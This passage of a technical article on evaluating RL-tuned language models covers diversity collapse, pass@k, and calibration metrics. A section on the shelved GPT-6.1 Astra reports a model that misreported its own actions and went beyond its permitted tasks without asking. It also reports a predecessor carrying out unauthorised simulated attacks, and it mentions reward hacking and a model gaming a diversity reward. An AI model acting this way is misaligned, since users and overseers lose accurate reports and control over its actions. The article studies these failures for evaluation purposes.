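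EleutherAI's figures come from supervised tuning, so they show how far each model generalises from examples of hacking, not what it would have learned from RL. They also cover only two model families. Still, the gap is large enough that developers shouldn't assume their own model will or won't reproduce Anthropic's result without running the panel on it.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

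Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same tests also found the model less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that balancing persistence against staying within the permitted scope was hard. A panel that tested for unfinished work but not for unauthorised steps would have found only the improvement.

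An outside evaluation of the earlier GPT-6 Astra points to a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through another organisation's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected some of the model's behaviour.

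OpenAI gave its behaviour tests far more weight in 2026 than it had with the GPT-4o update in 2025. It had released that update, which users liked, despite its experts' doubts, but in 2026 it held back a more capable model because of how the model behaved. OpenAI had promised this policy after the sycophancy episode, although it is unclear from the press reports whether the promise influenced the decision.

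OpenAI hasn't published the reward or the test scores, and comparing two releases can't isolate the reward's effect. Proxy-learning is a possible explanation, since a reward for finishing tasks would encourage a model to push through obstacles, and asking for permission can look like one. The company could reasonably decide against shipping the model even without knowing the cause. According to Digital Trends, it plans to investigate what caused the regression while it continues to refine the model. Training again from the same checkpoint with a penalty for unauthorised steps would be a useful experiment, if the resulting model were tested both for persistence and for whether it stays within what it was authorised to do.

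## Variation across repeated samples

The panels described so far grade each response on its own, so a model could keep its score on every panel while giving nearly the same response whenever someone repeats a request. A reward that scores single responses can't require variety, so RL may reduce variety without affecting the training curve. Developers can check by sampling the same prompts many times from each checkpoint and comparing how much the responses differ. Researchers use the term "diversity collapse" for a large drop in variety after RL.

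### How to measure the spread

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled K = 16 responses to each of N = 500 prompts, at a temperature of 1, from models before and after RL. Let D be a measure that takes a set of texts and gives a higher number the more they differ, and let Oᵢ be the set of responses to prompt i. They calculated

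per-input diversity = (1/N) Σᵢ D(Oᵢ)

cross-input diversity = D(the first response from each of O₁, …, O_N)

Diversity can be measured across a model's repeated responses to one request (per-input diversity) or across its responses to different requests (cross-input diversity). A model that had memorised one poem for every topic would have no per-input diversity, but its poems could still differ greatly between topics.

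Kirk and colleagues used three measures for D. The first is the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that are distinct. "The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain six words, four of them distinct, so the share for single words is 4/6, or 0.67. Long texts repeat more words than short ones, so the researchers corrected for length. They also averaged the measure over n from 1 to 5. The second measure uses a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the embeddings. The third uses a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. A set of responses counts as more diverse if it has more contradictions and fewer entailments.

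Developers need more than one measure of diversity because responses can share a meaning without sharing words. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models with GRPO and tested them on NoveltyBench, which counts how many responses to an open request differ in meaning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of four-word sequences that were distinct barely moved, from 93.9% to 92.8%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the share of distinct sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. A developer who measured only distinct sequences would have concluded that RL made the larger model slightly more varied.

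### Generalisation and diversity under RLHF

Kirk and colleagues studied how each stage of RLHF affects a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs and the diversity of its outputs. They tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised training on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then with PPO against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model, using the same reward model to select the best sample. For a second task, instruction following, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer.

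RLHF beat supervised tuning on every test set, familiar or new, but whether it also generalised better depended on the test. When the summarisers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, all the methods lost a similar amount of performance, so RLHF stayed ahead mainly because it was already ahead. On AlpacaEval, a fairly mild change of instructions, the drops were again similar, although RLHF's win rate against the supervised model rose by about 3.5 points. RLHF's advantage was clearest on instructions with several steps, the hardest change tested, where its performance dropped much less than the supervised model's.

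The gains came with a loss of diversity. On the Reddit task, the RLHF model's responses to the same input were much less diverse than the supervised model's by n-grams and embeddings, though the entailment measure showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across different inputs fell only slightly. Best-of-16 selected responses with the same reward model, yet its cross-input diversity matched or exceeded the supervised model's on the n-gram and embedding measures, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the cross-input drop.

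Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among the instruction-following models. They suspected that their measures suit short texts, such as one-sentence summaries, and that RLHF's longer responses distort the comparison. The loss of diversity is well supported for summaries, where the same trends appeared in a second model family, but it may not extend to other kinds of writing.

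A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity. The drop in diversity is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the supervised model, which was more diverse. It suggests that the trained policies were not close to the optimum of the penalised objective.

### The same measures under RLVR

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied the three measures of per-input diversity to a model trained on problems with checkable answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps with GRPO and separately with DAPO, which relaxes one of GRPO's clipping limits to encourage exploration. At each checkpoint they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts. All three measures fell steadily under both algorithms, including the entailment measure, which had shown no difference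 in the RLHF study.

To see what the responses had in common, Zhang and colleagues collected three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Among these, algebra and other symbolic steps increased much faster than stock phrases or restatements of the problem. Still, for most prompts, the responses fell into two to four clusters with similar steps rather than all following a single derivation.

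The repetition was stronger on training prompts. At step 50, Zhang and colleagues counted 856 repeated symbolic runs on training prompts and 840 on unseen ones. By step 200, the counts were 4,673 and 3,476. Developers should therefore report the two separately, because sampling only training prompts will overestimate the loss of variation on new ones.

Repeated sampling can also help show whether a supposedly held-out prompt leaked into RL training. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that samples 32 responses to a prompt and measures how few edits it takes to turn each one into the most similar other response. Across eight models, it gave a training prompt a more suspicious score than an unseen one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too weak to determine whether a single prompt leaked. For four of the models, the unseen problems also came from different sources,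 such as recent competitions, so difficulty may account for part of the difference. For the other four, which the researchers trained under controlled conditions, the average was about 68%.

### What pass@k measures

For problems with checkable answers, researchers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

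pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n responses, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The usual estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 16 and k = 8, it is 3,003/12,870, so the estimate is 0.77.

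Substituting c/n for p in the pass@k formula would give 1 − (14/16)⁸, or 0.66. This estimate is too low on average because the formula flattens as p rises, so samples with too few correct answers lower the result more than samples with too many raise it. The estimate based on C(n, k) is unbiased, but it can still be very noisy when k = n, because each problem then scores 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise.

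Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.2, while the RL model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| RL model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The RL model is more than twice as likely as the base model to solve a randomly chosen problem in a single try, but the base model is more likely to solve it when both get four or more tries.

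On any one problem, pass@k for a given k depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. The RL model can therefore score below the model it was trained from only if it has become less likely to solve some of the problems. Losing variety among correct answers doesn't lower pass@k, since a model that always writes the same correct proof scores 1 at every k. Researchers call both losses diversity collapse, but a developer who cares about different ways of solving a problem has to measure that variety directly.

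### The dispute over high k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other groups had tuned by RLVR. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The tuned models led with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

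A base model with 128 tries may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME'24, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case for the base model. The samples are small, but they show no sign that lucky guesses favour the base model.

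Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for the same effect at k = 1, 5 and 10 and found no consistent collapse. They compared tuned models of 1.5 billion parameters with the distilled model from which training had started. Two of these models, DeepScaleR and II-Thought, changed as follows, in points:

| Model and benchmark | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, AIME'24 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
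| DeepScaleR, AIME'25 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC'23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME'24 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| II-Thought, AIME'25 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| II-Thought, AMC'23 | +6.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

On benchmarks this small, even the largest loss in the table amounts to about one problem, so Hochlehnert and colleagues were right not to call this a collapse. But the tuned model's lead was smaller at k = 10 than at k = 1 in five of the six rows, as one would expect if the base model were going to overtake it at a higher k. A third RL-tuned model, Open-RS3, had little or no lead at k = 1 and didn't show this pattern.

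It would be neat if the different ranges of k explained the whole disagreement. Two papers from 2026 give enough of the curve to check. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Both used GRPO and sampled 256 responses per problem:

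| Study and benchmark | GRPO's lead at k = 1 | Base model overtakes | GRPO's lead at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 | +13.0 | Between k = 4 and 8 | −3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 | +3.4 | Between k = 8 and 16 | −6.6 |
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | +14.9 | Between k = 64 and 256 | −0.8 |
| Zhou, MATH-500 | +39.6 | Not by k = 256 | +1.0 |

The range of k explains part of the disagreement. A study that stopped at k = 10 would have missed the reversal on Omni-MATH and probably the one on AIME 2025. But it would have caught the reversal that Chen and colleagues found on MATH-500, where Zhou found none, so the starting model and the training data must matter too. Li and colleagues found another exception when they tuned Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. Its average pass@128 on four competition benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 53.4%, with gains on two and slight losses on the other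 two.

Some of the reversals are also weaker than they look. The 6.6-point loss on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30. Zhou trained three models with different seeds, and the 95% interval around their average on Omni-MATH is about ±1.6 points, wide enough to include no loss. The best evidence for a loss at high k is that Yue and colleagues found it consistently across models and benchmarks, and that there are larger drops elsewhere. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found a 9.8-point loss on OlympiadBench at k = 256 with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm.

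### Where the lost problems go

Chen and colleagues argue that the cause is continued training on problems the model can already solve. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that one sample solves the problem, is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is close to zero for large k unless p is tiny. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most, which makes the model less likely to find solutions to other problems.

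Chen and colleagues' training curves fit this account. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training set, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256.

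Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing new, because larger losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. In their runs, the tuned model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The argument is sound, but the base model may have been able to solve those problems too. If its chance of solving a problem on a single try is 0.002, it has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 tries and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256. Developers should therefore sample the unchanged base model again and count how many problems it appears to gain. The paper does include an analysis of sampling noise.

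According to Zhou, the loss occurs on "boundary" prompts, which the base model can answer correctly but usually gets wrong. On these prompts, the probability p that a response is correct is between roughly 0.2% and 10%. At p = 1%, a group of eight responses contains no correct one about 92% of the time, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates on other prompts change the same parameters, and the rare correct answer may disappear before training rewards it.

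In a study of 3,000 prompts, pass@256 on boundary prompts fell by 39 points after GRPO. The counts behind this result are hard to reconcile. Zhou reports that an average of 654 boundary prompts went from solved to unsolved, but gives the equivalent figure for all prompts as 201. One of these figures must be wrong unless they use different units.

The two explanations lead to nearly opposite remedies. Chen and colleagues train mainly on problems with few or no successes. Zhou removes from GRPO the prompts that the base model failed eight times and uses a KL penalty to keep the model's responses to them close to the base model's. Both remedies brought pass@256 to at least the base model's level on the benchmarks tested. Both can work partly because they differ from ordinary GRPO in how they treat groups where every response is wrong. Chen and colleagues' method makes each response in such a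 group less likely, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

One of Zhou's control runs is some evidence against the idea that training on solved problems causes the loss. Zhou dropped the protected prompts and trained on the rest, and the model reached a pass@256 of 70.5%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. This was a single run on a different model, so it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, but their explanation may not apply to every training set.

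Both papers support stopping training earlier. In another of Zhou's single runs, the step-300 checkpoint had the same pass@1 as the final checkpoint at step 1,000, and its pass@256 was 1.8 points higher.

### What sameness can show

On a question with one right answer, developers want the responses to agree. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95, per-input diversity will probably fall, and this drop is not a problem. To check whether the model has lost methods and not just errors, a developer can compare how only the correct responses from each checkpoint reach the answer. The comparison should use the same number of correct responses from each checkpoint, because a larger sample has more chances to include a rare method.

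With open requests, by contrast, repeated answers can be a problem even when each one is acceptable. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times to suggest one shop for a leather wallet, and it named Amazon every time. A user who wanted more ideas would gain nothing by asking again. When a model gives many open requests the same opening, structure or tone, it may have learned a template that scores well. Measuring cross-input diversity helps detect such a template because it often carries over from one topic to another.

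Low diversity alone doesn't show that the reward caused it. The model may have learned a template from supervised examples, or RL may have strengthened a habit that doesn't earn higher reward. To test whether a template raises the reward, a developer can remove it from some responses without changing the content, then score both versions with the reward model. If the reward drops but people find the edited responses just as good, the reward is probably encouraging the template. A control run with random reward would also help identify the cause.

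Whether a loss at high k matters depends on how people will use the model. Pass@1 measures how often someone who asks once will get a correct answer. A program that generates 100 candidate solutions and checks them all depends on pass@100 instead, so it might do better with the base model or an earlier checkpoint. A high pass@100 is of little use without a reliable way to recognise the correct candidate.

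### Controlling for temperature, length and quality

Changing the sampling temperature changes how varied a model's outputs are, without any training. Suppose a model prefers one token to another by 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the setting Yue and colleagues used, the odds become 9^(1/0.6), or about 39 to 1, and at 2 they become 3 to 1. A developer should therefore measure each checkpoint's quality and diversity at several temperatures, as Li and colleagues did for settings from 0.2 to 1.2. If the tuned model matches the starting model on both at a higher temperature, users can recover the variety by raising the temperature.

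Sampling settings can also exclude responses that the model could otherwise produce. Yue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Zhou all set top-p to 0.95. If a correct solution needs a token that this setting removes, it will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Their results therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a developer who wants to know what the model can still produce should repeat the test with top-p at 1.

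RL often changes response length, so comparisons of diversity need to control for it. A length-corrected n-gram measure helps, but Kirk and colleagues warn that most diversity measures still depend on length. A simple check is to compare responses of similar length, or cut them all to the same number of words, and see whether the difference in diversity remains. Cutting can hide variation, since two responses may begin alike and diverge later.

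Answer format can also affect pass@k. Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed expressions was correct, which raised the base model's scores on all their benchmarks. Base models often solve a problem without putting the answer in the expected place, so a strict grader would overstate what RL added. A lenient grader could understate it, because a response with several boxed answers gets several guesses.

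Quality is the most important control, because random text is extremely diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only valid responses:

effective diversity = number of different valid responses / K

They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the inputs and let the model decide what the program should do. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the inputs. For 100 creative writing prompts, they used a language model to judge quality and similarity.

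With this control, models tuned on human preferences, especially with RL, had higher effective diversity than base models or models with supervised tuning alone, even though they often looked less diverse on ordinary measures. In an invented example, a base model and a tuned model each write 20 programs. The base model writes 5 valid programs, all different, while the tuned model writes 16 valid programs, of which 8 are distinct. The tuned model has more effective diversity (8/20 against 5/20), although its valid programs are more repetitive. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in code, where preference-tuned models wrote less varied valid programs but many more of them.

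Shypula and colleagues also give a version that compares pairs of responses, because the simple count can mislead when the number of responses varies. Their rule for code, as written, counts a pair with one valid and one invalid program as different. A model that gave the same valid program 10 times and failed 10 times would then score 100/190, or 0.53, despite producing only one distinct valid program. Developers can avoid this by taking the same number of responses from every checkpoint and using the simple count.

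### Putting diversity in the reward

A reward can encourage variety if it depends on the other responses in the group, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. Li and colleagues developed DARLING, a version for ordinary language. A classifier predicts which responses to a prompt mean the same thing, and the training program multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun, those two have their scores multiplied by 2/3, and the other two keep their full scores.

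With DARLING's reward, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 distinct responses on NoveltyBench, compared with 2.08 under GRPO and 5.28 before RL. It also had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than the GRPO model (55.2% against 48.7%). Rewarding diversity didn't reduce accuracy in the mathematics experiments, where Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 26.9% pass@1 and 61.0% pass@128 with DARLING, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% under GRPO.

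A model can learn to exploit a diversity measure that is part of its reward. Li and colleagues also tried multiplying quality by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than under GRPO.

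A developer who rewards diversity therefore needs to withhold a different measure of it for evaluation. NoveltyBench only partly meets that need for DARLING, because Li and colleagues trained the classifier in their reward on the same human labels as the benchmark's original classifier. The two classifiers may share mistakes, and a model could learn to produce responses that both wrongly treat as different. The gain in pass@128 is better evidence, since an automatic checker decided which answers were correct.

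## Calibration before and after RL

Repeated sampling shows how varied a model's answers are and, roughly, how certain the model is. A model that gives one answer 19 times out of 20 is presumably more certain than one that gives it 8 times. A model is well calibrated if its certainty matches how often it is right. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage calibration, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence.

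### Where the confidence comes from

Stated confidence is a number the model writes beside its answer. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the words it produced. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that reach the same answer.

RL affects a model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, and the agreement among its sampled answers differently. A correctness reward does not determine the confidence a model states. RL changes token probabilities directly, because it makes rewarded responses more likely. Agreement also tends to rise when diversity collapses, even on questions the model gets wrong. A report that "confidence rose after RL" means little unless it specifies which measure rose.

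Token probability is also hard to interpret for long answers. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is a reasonable estimate of the model's confidence in B. But if a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.99, their product is about 0.00004, regardless of the model's confidence in the result. Researchers often average over the length instead, but the probability of a typical token isn't the probability that the answer is correct.

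### Matching accuracy and ranking answers

Suppose a model gives N answers, where cᵢ is its confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins:

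Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, used earlier for transcript readers, is here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after RL, with the same confidence for every answer:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
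| Stated confidence | 65% | 92% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.243 | 0.258 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model became more accurate, but its Brier score got worse. When every answer has the same confidence c and the accuracy is a, the Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Higher accuracy lowered the first term from 0.24 to 0.21, while overconfidence raised the second from 0.0025 to 0.0484. If the model's confidence after RL had been 70%, its score would have been 0.21. The ECE of 0.05 before RL could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of 60% accuracy on 100 questions is about 5 points.

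ECE can also improve simply because accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 92% confidence has an ECE of 0.32 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.22 when it is right 70% of the time.

Confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for choosing between answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 30% that are wrong. Suppose another model with the same accuracy assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its ECE is about 0.28 with ten bins, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who learned the pattern could reject every mistake. Developers should report both ECE and AUROC, along with accuracy and average confidence.

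### Calibration after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. OpenAI's post-training had several parts, so this comparison alone can't show that RLHF was responsible.

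*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares training stages of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and measures confidence by how its sampled answers spread across different meanings. The base model and a version with supervised tuning were fairly well calibrated. A version also tuned with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

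The paper attributes the difference to the training loss. The first two versions minimised a proper loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and DPO's loss lacks this property. The comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO does not sample and score outputs during training. Still, the comparison suggests that the training objective matters more than whether a model has been tuned.

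### What GRPO does to ranking

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and found that its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their measure is positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE counted only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They calculated it from token probabilities. The text attributes the result to AIME24 with eight samples per problem, but the results table gives those two figures as averages over five benchmarks:

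| Average over five benchmarks | Before RL | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Ordinary ECE fell, so whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues introduced PCE because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, which is a fair concern. But their formula for PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can never exceed ECE. Yet for AIME24 after training, the table lists a PCE of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370. They may have divided PCE by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers, in which case the two columns aren't comparable.

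AIME24 is also a weak test of a change this small because it has only 30 problems. Sampling each problem eight times gives 240 responses, but responses to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of damage because it doesn't depend on this formula and also appeared in the model's stated confidence, for which average AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532.

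Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied only ranking. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the model gave a right answer a higher average log probability per token than a wrong one. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, this score fell steadily during GRPO training while accuracy improved.

To explain this, they first rewrite GRPO's update in terms of pairs, each made up of a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. Let t be the right answer's average log probability minus the wrong one's. GRPO pushes up the average of t, whereas the ranking score depends only on how often t is above zero. Suppose t is 0.1 for each of three pairs, so all three are ranked correctly. If training changes the values to 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1, the average doubles to 0.2, but only one pair is still ranked correctly.

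This shows that GRPO doesn't protect the ranking, but not that it must damage it. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs because GRPO overfits easy examples, which makes both right and wrong answers more probable.

Their alternative, CAPO, replaces the average of t with a loss that puts the most weight on pairs in the wrong order. It also leaves out right answers to which the base model gave a very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which the base model gave a very high probability, which may be nearly correct. On AIME 2025, the ranking score was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.79 and 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. Filtering GRPO's training examples in the same way, without the new loss, didn't improve the ranking.

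CAPO's measure compares answers to the same question, so a model gets no credit for being less confident on harder questions. The measure is informative only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and RL changes which questions those are. A before-and-after comparison should use the questions with mixed results at both checkpoints.

### Stated confidence after correctness-only RL

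Researchers have also asked models to state their confidence as a number after training them with a reward only for correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model on mathematics and, separately, on code.

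| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Damani and colleagues, other tasks | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94% → 96% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, other tasks | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92% → 95% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 91% → 91% |
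| Fan and colleagues, code | 46% → 58% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 87% → 76% |

ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the last column is an upper limit on average confidence. The two are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin.

ECE fell on every task used for training, but mostly because the models became more accurate. In the mathematics runs of Fan and colleagues, accuracy rose by 27 points and ECE fell by the same amount. On HotpotQA, the model's Brier score after RL was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. It would get the same scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer, so its lower ECE is not evidence of better judgement. On the other tasks in the table, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose.

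The code result is an exception, since ECE fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose, but it varied widely across the three training seeds, with a reported spread of ±0.07. Fan and colleagues also found that stated confidence ranked mathematics answers better after GRPO, with AUROC rising from 0.64 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues found the opposite with the same model, algorithm and collection of training problems. Whether RL improves or hurts calibration may depend on details such as how the prompt asks for confidence, so developers can't assume that it will hurt calibration in their own run.

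### Putting confidence in the reward

A scoring rule gives a score to a stated confidence once the outcome is known. It is proper if the best strategy, on average, is to state the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and Damani and colleagues subtract it from the correctness reward in a method they call RLCR:

r = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

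p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence, and 0.44 if it states 92%.

Not every proper scoring rule can be added to the correctness reward without encouraging deliberate wrong answers. The logarithmic score gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. With this score added, a model that reports 50% confidence and is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A deliberate wrong answer therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever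 the chance of success is below about 65%. The Brier version avoids this problem because its expected reward for an honest attempt, p², is never negative. Rewarding calibration without correctness would also encourage deliberate wrong answers, since a certain failure is easy to predict.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with correctness-only RL had an ECE of 0.37 and accuracy of 63.0%, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%. Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

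Later methods address a weakness in how models learn to state their confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three untuned models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. RL can reinforce only what a model samples, so it can rarely reward low confidence. Their method, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised tuning before RL. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence to the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then balance the examples across confidence levels, and they don't train the model to imitate the reasoning in wrong answers.

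Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and reads the confidence from their relative probability instead of sampling a number. Because this value changes smoothly with the model's parameters, they can train it by ordinary regression while RL trains the answers. CREDO's confidence values are also much finer-grained, giving 372 possible thresholds for rejecting answers on mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR.

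| Study and method | ECE, trained on the tested task | ECE, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, CalibSFT then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |
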